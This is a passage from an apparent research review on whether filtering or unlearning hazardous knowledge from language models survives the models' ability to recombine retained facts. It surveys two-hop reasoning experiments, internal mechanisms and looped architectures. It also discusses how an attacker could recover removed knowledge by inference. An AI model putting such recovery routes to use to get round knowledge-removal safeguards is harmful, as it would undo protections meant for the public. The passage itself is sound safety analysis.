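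If a dangerous field consists largely of such knowledge, then premise 1 is false for much of it, and a developer who removes the written record removes knowledge that a model can't restore by logic alone. This would fit Roger's guess that virology is very hard to rediscover while known classes of software vulnerability are not. But Wu, Choi, Qian and their colleagues all tested encyclopaedic or fictional facts, so their results don't show how much of a hazardous field consists of such knowledge.

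A good reply to this argument is that a strong reasoner doesn't need strict entailment to recover a deleted fact. Wu and colleagues' invented world contains an example. None of its 48 rules yields anyone's birthplace, so by the formal definition, a developer could deeply unlearn the fact that Sloane Lee was born in Washington state by deleting it alone. But to make the world realistic, the team gave most children the same birthplace as one of their parents, so anyone who knows where Sloane Lee's parents were born can make a good guess.

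*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole test on this sort of inference. In one example, a model has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. The conclusion that Fuji is a volcano isn't certain, since meteorites make craters too, but hardly anyone would doubt it. In another example, a model has forgotten the name of a company's chief executive but may still know who oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs the important decisions. These clues are weak individually but together point to one person.

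In place of a yes-or-no closure, Wei and colleagues use a score. Let G be the facts that the model retains, each with a measure of the model's confidence in it, and let e be the fact that the developer wanted to remove. A function f(G, e) gives the strength with which a judge can infer e from G. The removal succeeds at level γ if

f(G, e) ≤ γ

Whether the model's remaining facts imply the removed knowledge depends, by definition, on the judge, so the same removal can succeed against a weak reasoner and fail against a strong one even if those facts don't change.

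The team cannot list everything in G, so they search the area around the deleted fact. Starting from its subject, they take candidate facts from a reference database such as Wikidata and ask the unlearned model whether each is true, allowing "yes", "no" or "unknown". They keep a fact if the model answers "yes" and the entropy of its answer probabilities is at most 1 bit, which means the probabilities are fairly concentrated. If the model puts 80% on "yes" and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.92 and they keep the fact. At 70%, the entropy is about 1.18 and they reject it. The search then continues from the objects of the accepted facts, up to a fixed number of hops. Finally, the team uses a powerful language model, which they checked against human experts, to rate how strongly the collected facts support the deleted one.

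Wei and colleagues found that the usual tests, which ask only for the deleted fact, overestimate how well unlearning works. Even related facts that the model held with low confidence could considerably undermine a removal. This is better evidence of recomposition than the multi-hop benchmarks offer, because here the surrounding facts support the deleted one. But it is evidence about what someone could infer from the model's knowledge, not about what the unlearned model could infer itself. The judge is a separate, stronger model that is given all the relevant facts, whereas the unlearned model would have to find them among everything else it knows.

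Plausible inference also becomes less reliable when a task needs many missing pieces. If a model has to estimate ten independent values and gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. A better reasoner that gets each value right 99% of the time will get all ten right about 90% of the time. Modest improvements in single guesses can therefore make a large difference to the whole, which is a reason not to take comfort from the failures of current models.

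Some values can't be worked out by even the best reasoner, because the remaining facts are compatible with several answers. If those facts make two towns equally likely as a person's birthplace, reasoning can't settle which one is right. In experimental subjects, theory often narrows a value to a range, and only measurement can narrow it further. How much protection this provides depends on how precise the answer has to be. A baker who gets the amount of baking powder slightly wrong still has an edible cake and can correct the recipe next time. Other tasks tolerate less error, or give so little feedback that the person can't tell which estimate was wrong.

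Manual skill is a separate obstacle, and developers shouldn't credit removal for it. If nobody ever wrote a skill down, a model lacks it whether or not developers filter the training text. Removal can only affect knowledge that was in the text, and it should last longest for recorded measurements and results that the remaining text doesn't imply.

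## Can models combine facts they learned separately?

When the remaining facts imply a removed one, a model can recover it only by combining them. In the Ross family, it would have to use both Camila's marriage and the identity of Wyatt's father, though it may have learned them from otherwise unrelated documents. Researchers usually study this ability with two-hop questions, which require only two facts, and don't let the model write out its reasoning. Without deleting anything from the model, these experiments measure whether it can combine facts in the way hidden recomposition would require.

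The main difficulty is that a model may reach a correct answer by a shortcut instead of combining the facts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that models frequently do this. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested for shortcuts with 216 questions about long texts. They deleted the evidence for one step of a question and checked whether the model still got the answer, which should be impossible if it needed that step. Sixteen models had ordinary scores within 14 points of each other but differed by up to 59 points on this measure.

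Researchers can't cleanly delete facts from a model's weights, so they test knowledge stored there by looking for questions that already lack a shortcut.

### Real facts with the shortcuts taken out

Yang and colleagues, who proposed the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics, published such a test in November 2024. They started from about 100,000 questions based on Wikidata and applied several filters:

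- They dropped a question if any name for its subject and any name for its answer occurred in the same document. They checked six public training corpora, with about 4.8 billion distinct documents between them.
- They dropped questions whose bridge entity is easy to guess from the subject's name. The University of Washington, for instance, is obviously in the United States.
- They asked each model the question again without the subject, for instance with "the person" in place of Scarlett Johansson's name. If the model still answered correctly, it might have been guessing, and they ignored the question for that model.
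- They also ignored correct answers in which the model had written out the bridge entity first.

This left 7,232 questions. For each model, the team considered only the questions for which the model knew both facts. They call the share of these it answered correctly latent composability.

The best of the 41 models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 8.4%, and GPT-4o, at 7.6%. Both date from 2024, and newer models do better. Scores varied greatly with the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, as in "the national anthem of the country where this person was born", Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, as in "the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year this person was born", they scored 6.7% and 5.7%. The overall averages are low mainly because 6,975 of the questions go through a year and only 166 through a country.

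Yang and colleagues suspect that training text combines facts about countries more often than facts about years, but they did not test this. If the pattern held generally, how well a removal lasted would depend on what kind of item connects the remaining facts. A developer who tested only facts connected by years would conclude that the model could not rebuild the removed knowledge, while one who tested only facts connected by countries would conclude that it could.

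On a similar set of questions without the filtering, the models' composability was about three times as high. In an older, widely used set of two-hop questions about celebrities, 85% of the questions had a subject and answer that appeared together in a single public corpus.

No outsider can check what GPT-4o was trained on, so some shortcuts may remain. To estimate how many, the team searched Google for the subject and answer of each country question and discarded any pair that appeared together on a web page. Composability fell by only about 3% of its value. The team also studied OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data in the exact order it was used. For 110 questions, OLMo had learned both facts at some point, the subject and answer had never appeared together in its training data, and the model was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at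 some stage of training, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts. These are few answers from a small model, but they are hard to explain unless it combined the facts.

### Two invented facts

Researchers who invent the facts don't have to guess what a model has read. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans made up 693 triplets, each made of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in the city of Showing.

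They used 450 of the triplets to teach the skill. For these, the training data contained both the single facts and the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), once with a written chain of thought and once with only the answer. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts. Every question appeared in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 question-answer pairs. A model that had learned to combine facts in general, instead of memorising 450 answers, should have answered the two-hop questions about the other 243 triplets too.

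Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Accuracy can miss a weak ability, so the researchers also checked the probabilities that the two open models, Llama and Qwen, gave to each answer. The correct answer, a city, was no more probable than a city taken at random from another question. Two attempts to help the models by intervening inside the network also failed.

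If this held for all knowledge, it would greatly help removal, because a model could keep every fact needed to infer the removed knowledge and still be unable to infer it without writing down the steps. The first version of the paper, from 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*. The 2025 revision has a milder title, and its other experiments justify the change.

In one of them, Balesni and colleagues put both facts about a couple in the same training document, and Llama 3 8B then answered some of the two-hop questions. This is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because Russ and Showing occur in one document and the model can learn to associate them directly, the shortcut that Yang and colleagues tried to exclude. Placing a few irrelevant details about the couple between the two facts had little effect on accuracy, but facts about three other couples lowered it, and facts about ten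 reduced it to chance. Even then, the model gave correct answers somewhat higher probability than random ones.

Llama 3 8B also had some success, without any extra training, when the prompt contained both facts, shuffled together with those of ten other couples, so the model didn't have to retrieve anything from its weights. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in much larger open models, including DeepSeek and Kimi. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, the models answered every two-hop question correctly. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly, although they knew every fact involved. On four-hop questions, they got no more than 12% right. These figures may be too high, because the team excluded questions whose subject and answer are directly linked in Wikidata but did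 not check whether the two appeared together in training text.

Models can also struggle to combine facts given in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, far less text than commercial models of that size. In one test, the models read three short sentences giving people's birth years and three saying that someone was born in the same year as someone else, followed by a question asking for a birth year. The best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text came with the question.

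After hazardous knowledge is removed, a model that cannot combine two facts from memory may still combine them easily when a user or a search tool puts both in its prompt.

### One invented fact and one real one

Balesni and colleagues got their most important result by pairing invented facts with real ones. They made 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts connecting fictional people to real things. One of these facts was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. The researchers trained it on the invented facts alone, with no examples of two-hop questions, and then asked who created Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language.

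Across the datasets, the models answered about 20% of such questions correctly without a chain of thought. A shortcut can't explain these correct answers, because no text mentioned Nadia Hassan-Virtanen and Martin Odersky together.

The 20% should be compared with what the models could have achieved. They recalled more than 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones. Assuming that these two kinds of recall are independent, the share of questions for which a model knew both facts was about

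0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64

Dividing 0.20 by 0.64 gives 0.31, so the models reached a little less than a third of the accuracy their knowledge allowed. This estimate is rough because the percentages are averages over 63 types of question, accuracy varied widely between types, and a few of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses.

If this result held generally, a model would make some connections between separately learned facts without writing anything, but would miss most of the connections it could make. For a developer, that is much less reassuring than the result for two invented facts. A third of the possible inferences may be enough for an attacker who can ask many questions, though they would help less if the attacker can't recognise a correct answer.

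The researchers were surprised that one real fact made such a difference, and left the explanation to future work. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues that the problem is how ordinary fine-tuning stores a new fact. Shi repeated the half-invented test with Llama 3 8B, which scored 17%. The ceiling was 67%, which the model would have scored if the question had named the real thing directly. A training method that stores the invented facts differently raised the score to 49%, almost three quarters of the ceiling, without any two-hop examples. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it raised the score from 11% to 41%.

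So at least part of the failure comes from how researchers inserted the facts, and it is not a fixed limit on what such networks can combine. This matters because the facts that support a removed item usually come from pretraining. Shi's models combined real facts they already knew about half the time, although Shi did not screen those questions for shortcuts as strictly as Yang and colleagues did. Experiments that add all the facts by fine-tuning may therefore underestimate how well models combine what they already know.

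### People who never appear in combined sentences

Training a model from scratch on invented text avoids this problem, because every fact then comes from pretraining. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100,000 invented people. Each person has a birthday, a city of birth, a university, a field of study, an employer, a city of work, and one friend and one enemy from the same population. The friends and enemies allow two-hop questions, such as where Marcus Halloway's friend was born.

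The researchers divided the people into two groups of 50,000 so that nobody had a friend or enemy in the other group. The training text included an ordinary biography of each person in five different wordings. For one group only, it also included sentences that combined two facts, in various formats. After pretraining, the researchers trained the model further on two-hop questions about three quarters of that group. They then tested it on the remaining quarter and on the other 50,000 people, who had never appeared in a combined sentence.

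With biographies alone, the model answered 97% of single-fact questions but only 1% to 2% of two-hop questions for both groups. The table shows what the added text changed.

| Text added for one group | Example | Two-hop accuracy, people in the added text | Two-hop accuracy, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that leave out the friend's name | "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." | 0.54 | 0.01 |
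| Sentences that give the friend's name | "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Database-style records that leave out the name | Marcus Halloway, friend's city of birth, Ashford | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Sentences and records, both with and without the name | All of the above | 0.76 | 0.01 |

The right column shows the main finding. Karmim and colleagues tried nine kinds of added text, and two-hop accuracy for people not mentioned in that text always stayed between 0.01 and 0.02. With some formats the model also forgot many single facts about those people, which would explain part of the failure, but with the best format it still knew 82% of them. A more modern model design based on Llama, with the same number of parameters, showed the same pattern.

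Sentences that named the friend did not help by themselves, probably because they were too easy. A model that has already learned where Delia Crane was born can predict "Ashford" from her name without connecting the city to Marcus Halloway. When a sentence omits her name, the model has to make that connection during training.

The model may have scored 0.76 by memorising answers. The questions were new to the last stage of training, but the pretraining text may have stated their answers outright, as it does in the sentence about Marcus Halloway's friend and Ashford. If the model was combining facts, knowing both single facts should have helped it. But when it knew both, it answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly, which is lower than its score over all questions. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the added text teaches associations about particular people rather than a reusable method.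 The model also did not learn to answer three-hop questions, on which accuracy stayed at 0.01 to 0.02 for everyone.

This doubt matters little for removing hazardous knowledge. The model may have combined facts about the people in the added text or memorised the answers, but either way it could not combine facts about anyone else. If the same held for large models and real text, a developer could leave the supporting facts in place, provided that no remaining text combines them.

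These findings may not apply to real systems. The main experiments used a model with 124 million parameters, and the largest that Karmim and colleagues trained had 774 million. All the text was synthetic, and the only relations between people were friend and enemy. The baseline model was also trained on the same 60 million tokens about 650 times, whereas most facts in a commercial model's training data appear in many different contexts. Karmim and colleagues argue that size does not matter, because adding parameters cannot supply a missing training signal. That is true if each fact needs its own signal. But a larger model might learn from varied text how to combine facts in general, then apply that method to facts that no text has combined. The results for OLMo and for the half-invented facts somewhat support this possibility.

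### What kind of exposure a fact needs

People outside the added text never appeared in any part of a combined sentence, so the experiment can't show which part matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the parts in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 arbitrary facts about 2,000 invented items, together with 273,600 two-hop examples. They kept 5% of the facts out of all the two-hop examples, so the network learned them only as single facts.

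The network eventually learned to use such a fact to find the bridge entity, but it never learned to use one to get from the bridge entity to the answer, however long it trained. In the earlier example, a network could work out where Russ's spouse was born even if no two-hop example had involved Russ's marriage. But it would need to have seen Hay's birthplace used as the final step of another question, perhaps one asking where the author of a novel was born, when that author is Hay.

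This is a much weaker requirement than the two facts appearing together in training, and it may explain why the results for real and invented facts differed so much. Plenty of ordinary text refers to a programming language indirectly and then mentions its creator, so Llama 3 8B's training data probably included the fact about Scala used as a final step. Invented birthplaces were used that way only in the 450 triplets in the teaching set.

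Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, found a possible reason. They measured how much two-hop knowledge, which is needed to answer questions that combine two facts, could fit in networks of different sizes. The results fitted the hypothesis that a network has to learn each fact twice to answer without written steps. With a chain of thought, learning each fact once seemed to be enough. The evidence is indirect, because they looked for the duplicate facts inside the network and didn't find them. If they are right, a model needs extra capacity to combine a fact with others without written steps, and it is more likely to use that capacity for common facts than for rare ones.

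The limit also depends on the network's design. Zhang and colleagues built a version that runs the same layers twice, a simple form of recurrent depth. It correctly answered 97% of questions in which only the final step had never appeared in a two-hop example, and 84% of those in which neither step had. With real facts from Wikidata, it reached 79% and 66%. A developer who relied on a lack of two-hop examples to keep deleted knowledge from being rebuilt would have to test again whenever the architecture changed.

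Repeating the layers doesn't guarantee success, though. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that an ordinary looped network did as badly as a standard one on questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-hop example. Some modified versions answered almost all of these questions, but only when they were trained to predict only the answers. When the networks were trained to predict every token, as language models are, their accuracy on these questions rose and then fell, even though they still remembered both facts.

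### If a filter removes the text that joins facts

If large models trained on ordinary text also need to see facts combined before they can combine them, filtering would remove more than the target knowledge. For example, physics books explain that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, and general cookery books explain how hot a batter must get before it sets. Books on high-altitude baking connect the two facts. A developer who filters out those books leaves both facts in the model but removes the text from which it would have learned to connect them. The removed conclusion would still be in the deductive closure, but the model would not reach it in a single forward pass.

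This would be an advantage of filtering over unlearning. A model that goes through unlearning has already been trained on the baking books, so it may lose the conclusions but keep what it learned from the books about combining the underlying facts. None of these experiments tests that, but it would fit the distillation experiment described earlier, in which a network that behaved as if it had never learned a skill still had a head start in relearning it.

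How much a filter protects depends on how specific the model's exposure to the facts must be. If the model must have seen the exact pair of facts together, a filter that catches the forbidden subject catches nearly all the relevant text. The filter would miss more under the weaker requirement that Zhang and colleagues found. For example, the effect of boiling temperature on food appears in text about pressure cookers, coffee and pasta, which a filter for high-altitude baking would not remove. A model could learn from that text to use the fact as a final step, and then use it for cakes. Facts that only specialists need would appear in fewer other contexts. A filtered model should therefore combine common facts in new ways more readily than rare ones. Yang and colleagues' results for countries and years are at least consistent with that.

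The protection would also be limited to answers without written steps. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's composability rose from 7.6% to 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. The models that completely failed to combine two invented facts without written steps could mostly do so in writing. Similarly, a model without the baking books could still explain why a cake collapses in the mountains if it first wrote down the boiling temperature, because doing so would let it make a connection that its training had not taught it to make internally.

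## What happens inside the network when facts are combined

Without written steps, a network must find the bridge entity and then use it in a single pass through its layers. Several teams have examined the activations between layers to see where this goes wrong.

### Two lookups in one pass

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such prompts from Wikidata and tested six open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. To find out what a model had computed by a given layer, they copied that layer's activation at one word into a different prompt that leads the model to name and describe whatever the activation represents. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as found at that layer.

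In the early layers, the activation at the word "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon. The middle layers carry this information to the last word of the prompt, where later layers use it to retrieve Yoko Ono. The table shows the layers at which this happened in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

| Stage | Mean layer, correct answers | Mean layer, wrong answers despite knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|
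| The bridge entity is readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information reaches the last word | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| The answer is readable at the last word | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the models failed, they generally found the bridge entity later, and information tended to move to the last word before they had found it. But two of the six models found it slightly earlier when they failed.

Timing matters because each layer has its own weights and runs only once. Suppose a network stores the fact about Lennon's marriage in layer 10. If it has identified Lennon by layer 9, layer 10 can supply Yoko Ono. If it doesn't identify him until layer 12, layer 10 has already run without that information, and the later layers don't store the fact. The same network can still complete "The spouse of John Lennon is" because that prompt provides his name from the start.

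To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues took an activation from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the pass continue from there. The earlier layers could then use information that the network had computed after they first ran. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that the model had got wrong, depending on the model and the word. But they counted a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. The result is good evidence that the missing fact was often available in earlier layers, but the model had no mechanism for selecting the right pair.

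In February 2024, Yang and colleagues tested whether larger models do better at both lookups, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types and the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. For the first lookup, they checked whether "the singer of 'Superstition'" made the activations point more strongly to Stevie Wonder than a phrase describing someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". At the best layer, it did so for 71% of prompts in the smallest model, 72% in the middle one and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

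For the second hop, the researchers adjusted the activations to strengthen the trace of Stevie Wonder. If the network was using that trace, its predictions should have moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts respectively, so the larger models were better at finding the bridge entity but no better at using it. The method examines one layer at a time and only the first token of a name, so it may have missed some of the reasoning. Results also varied widely between types of prompt. For prompts about the president of the country with a given national anthem, the second-hop figure was above 80% in all three models.

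LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and newer models answer many more such questions. Developers therefore can't assume from this pattern that models will stay weak at rebuilding deleted knowledge without written steps as they grow.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

Two-hop questions may also make the process look more orderly than it is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied the same reading technique to questions of up to four hops, using Llama 3 8B and an older model, GPT-J-6B. They included only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it could also supply each individual fact.

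On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as usual. In Llama, the averages were layer 4.6 for the bridge entity and layer 10.1 for the answer. On four-hop questions, however, the final answer was readable at the last word by layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.6. A network that worked strictly hop by hop couldn't have the answer before the first intermediate result. The evidence from GPT-J is weaker because it answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly, and on average the answer still appeared after the bridge entities.

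Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many items loosely connected to the words of the question, sometimes including the answer, and that deeper layers then select among these items. When the team disrupted the early-layer activations near the end of the question, the right answer became less likely, which suggests that the network uses this early recall.

That may be a good account of how models answer real four-hop questions, but it doesn't show that they combined four facts. An answer that appears before any of the steps leading to it looks a lot like a shortcut, and Liu and colleagues explain shortcuts as a form of early recall. The distinction is important for removed knowledge because a network can recall an answer early only if its weights already associate the answer with something in the question. If removal has eliminated that association, the network has to derive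 the answer, and the order of the layers matters again.

### Why the second lookup fails

The order in which facts are stored across the layers can't be the only reason models fail to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans point out that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, any two would be in the right order about half the time, so a model should answer about half of all two-hop questions. Yet their models did no better than chance when combining two invented facts.

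They also tried to impose the right order on Llama 3 8B by training it on the first facts with only layers 0 to 12 allowed to change, then on the second facts with only layers 12 to 24. The model still couldn't answer the two-hop questions. The staged training also made it worse at recalling single facts, so the test is imperfect, but the result is consistent with the other evidence.

The researchers hypothesize that the bridge entity takes two forms that don't match. When a network learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce an activation that makes "Hay" the next word. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to respond to the activation produced by reading "Hay" in the prompt. Training doesn't require these two activations to be similar, so the network may identify Hay as Russ's spouse but be unable to use that result to find Hay's birthplace. Written reasoning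 avoids the problem by putting "Hay" into the text, where the network can read it as a word.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested this idea by adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, in effect "Hay is Hay". In simple artificial tasks, this let networks answer two-hop questions they had otherwise failed. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a matching result for a simplified network. The extra examples align the two forms of the bridge entity, and the network combines the facts perfectly. Without them, the two forms remain almost unrelated and the network fails.

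It is unclear how far this carries over to harder tasks. Lin and colleagues used at most nine relations for the first hop and only one for the second. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) adapted the method to a task with 20 relations at either hop, and the network answered none of the two-hop questions.

A third explanation is that training never requires the later layers to learn the second lookup. Zhang and colleagues, who found that a fact must have served as the final step of some other two-hop question, also investigated why. When their eight-layer network completed a single fact, the lower layers had retrieved the answer by layer 5. The upper layers only passed it on, and a linear formula could reproduce almost everything they did. The formula fit much worse at that layer on two-hop questions, because the network had to combine the bridge entity with the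 second relation there.

Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the facts those layers had missed, using activations as input instead of words. The network became much better at the questions it had been failing, even though they added no new two-hop examples. The upper layers could evidently do the lookup once training required it.

These findings are compatible with the mismatch hypothesis. In the same network, the representations of the bridge entity as an intermediate result and as an input had a similarity of about zero, where 1 means identical direction. The missing training signal explains why this mismatch persisted.

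Venuto and Venuto offer the best evidence that a standard network can overcome the problem without changing its design. In October 2026 they reported training an eight-layer network similar to GPT-2 on invented facts. Facts shown on their own normally came at the start of the input, but in a two-hop question the second relation came one place later. So they repeated each of these facts with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved it into the later position. The network then learned to combine facts that had never appeared in any two-hop example, and eventually got all the test questions right.

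They also removed parts of this training to see which ones mattered:

- If only the facts missing from the two-hop examples appeared in the new position, the network failed to combine them. The facts that did appear in those examples had to be there too, apparently to connect the new format to the skill.
- If only some of the missing facts appeared in the new position, the network succeeded on only some of the questions.
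- If the training had no two-hop examples at all, the network failed on everything.

The network fully succeeded in a small world of 200 entities and 20 relations. In a larger world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, it improved but had not reached full accuracy when training ended.

This result weakens the hope, raised by the experiments on training exposure, that developers can stop a model from combining two facts by filtering out all text that combines them. The network combined two facts without training on any text that combined them, though it did need examples of combining other facts, and training on the two facts in a suitable form. Ordinary text states facts in many positions, so pretraining might supply suitable forms by accident, but nobody has shown that it does so for the supporting facts in a hazardous field.

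### What the skill costs to learn

Networks can take a long time to learn to combine facts, even when they are trained on suitable examples. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 facts and about 270,000 two-hop examples. After about 14,000 training steps, the network had fitted the examples almost perfectly but answered fewer than 10% of new two-hop questions built from the same facts. It needed about 50 times as many steps to approach full accuracy on these questions. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The network's accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps on questions built from facts that had appeared in no two-hop example.

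Wang and colleagues looked inside the network during this period. At first it mostly memorised each question with its answer. Gradually it built a circuit, a set of connected computations, whose lower layers find the bridge entity and whose upper layers look up the second fact. The upper layers needed their own copy of every fact they looked up, so the circuit had to store at most 80,000 items, compared with more than 310,000 for memorisation. Training usually includes a small penalty on large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less. But training doesn't favour making the extra copy of a fact that is never used as the second fact in a question. This fits Johnston and colleagues' finding that networks seem to learn each fact twice.

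The delay depends on the mix of training data. With 18 two-hop examples per fact instead of about seven, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training set. Long training also does not guarantee that a network will form a circuit for combining facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that grokking is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a circuit to form.

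Chains are also harder than some other inferences. Wang and colleagues trained a second network to compare two people's ages, and it succeeded even for people whose ages had not been compared with anyone's during training. It could look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers, so it didn't need a second copy of the facts. A removed fact may therefore be easier to confirm than to produce. To decide whether Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, a network could look up both sets of parents in parallel and compare them. To name Ron's sister, it would have to follow a chain from Ron to his parents and then to their daughter.

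In a harder version of the task, the training data omitted some entities' values and gave only comparisons between those entities and ones whose values were stated. The network correctly compared 99.3% of the test pairs in which both values were missing, while guessing would get a third right. Its activations showed that it had worked out most of the missing values during training. This is a form of recomposition, though it took very long training on a small world in which every comparison was reliable.

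Models need many more training examples to learn to combine longer chains of facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 networks on invented facts about 500 people with 20 relations. Two-hop questions required about 20,000 training examples, three-hop questions ten times as many and four-hop questions a hundred times as many. The requirement grew because longer chains allow more combinations of relations. When the team allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the network could learn four-hop questions from about 20,000 examples.

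Training order greatly affected how much data the network needed. When it learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, it needed only five times the original number of four-hop examples instead of a hundred times. It had built the early lookups before it needed the later ones. The amount of training data it needed still rose with each hop.

Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops in the worst case, provided that where the network directs its attention doesn't depend on the person in the question:

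L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the bits of precision in each number, d the width of the activations and H the number of attention heads, the components that move information between words. The formula is not very restrictive. For the smallest GPT-2, with 768 activations per word, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, it requires only one layer per 1.2 million hops. The trained networks provide stronger evidence that depth matters, because they looked up each successive bridge entity in a deeper layer.

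### Running the same layers again

Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical books on language models, explains recurrent depth with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that has 22 layers. Its activations go through all 22 layers in order, then through the same layers again. The model takes about as much computing as an ordinary 44-layer model, but far less memory for weights because it stores only 22 layers.

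In the Lennon example, suppose again that the fact about his marriage is in layer 10 and that the network doesn't identify him until layer 12:

1. In the first pass, layer 10 can't help, because the network hasn't found the bridge entity yet.
2. At layer 12, the activation comes to stand for John Lennon.
3. The remaining layers run, and the activation returns to layer 1.
4. In the second pass, layer 10 receives an activation that already stands for Lennon, and retrieves Yoko Ono.

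The network no longer needs a second copy of the fact in a later layer, but layer 10 still has to recognise Lennon in this form. Training with repeated layers encourages this because the same weights must handle both words from the prompt and intermediate results. In Zhang and colleagues' looped network, the similarity between the two forms of the bridge entity rose from about zero to 0.81.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) compared such networks with ordinary ones on invented facts. A four-layer network that ran its layers twice learned to combine facts that had never appeared in a two-hop example. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does the same amount of computation, never learned to. It could find the bridge entity even for these facts but couldn't complete the second hop, as the other work on standard networks would predict.

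Kohli and colleagues then trained four-layer networks on progressively longer chains. With eight passes, a network learned chains of up to 16 hops. Given more passes at test time, it could answer questions of up to 24 hops, longer than any in its training. A version trained with a varying number of passes needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master four hops, but very few more to reach 19. It seems to have learned a general rule for following chains, after which each additional hop took little extra training. This differs sharply from the steep rise in examples that Yao and colleagues found, though Kohli and colleagues used a smaller world and always trained from easy questions to hard ones.

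After a certain number of passes, further passes began to lower the network's confidence in the right answer, which the researchers call overthinking. The effect was worse on harder questions because the network's confidence was lower from the start. Zhang and Chen's failure with an ordinary looped network suggests that the gains also depend on the design and the training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, when neither fact had appeared in a two-hop example, a looped network based on Llama got 54% of the questions right, compared with 84% for the one based on GPT-2.

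*Beyond Parameters* (2025), which Raschka summarises, found that looping a network, or running the same layers repeatedly, left the amount it could memorise almost unchanged but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. This matters for capability removal because a looped model should retain no more of the removed text than an ordinary model with the same number of weights, but it may be able to infer more from what it retained.

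The news outlet The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, whose hidden reasoning is unusually strong, works this way. Raschka considers this highly likely, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would be consistent with two passes through a stack of layers as deep as GPT-4's, or with an ordinary stack twice as deep, but not with dozens of passes through a stack as deep as GPT-4's.

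## Can models infer a censored fact from scattered hints?

In two-hop questions, the training text states both facts the model must combine. But a conclusion can also rest on many documents that each contain only a hint. Suppose a developer filters out every book on high-altitude baking but keeps thousands of ordinary recipes. In those recipes, cooks in Denver and La Paz tend to use slightly less baking powder than cooks in London. None of the recipes mentions altitude, and one recipe proves nothing, since its author may prefer flatter cakes. Together, they imply that baking at high altitude requires less baking powder. A model that picked up this rule in training would have acquired knowledge its developer had tried to remove, and the developer could not trace it to any single document.

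### Where the method came from

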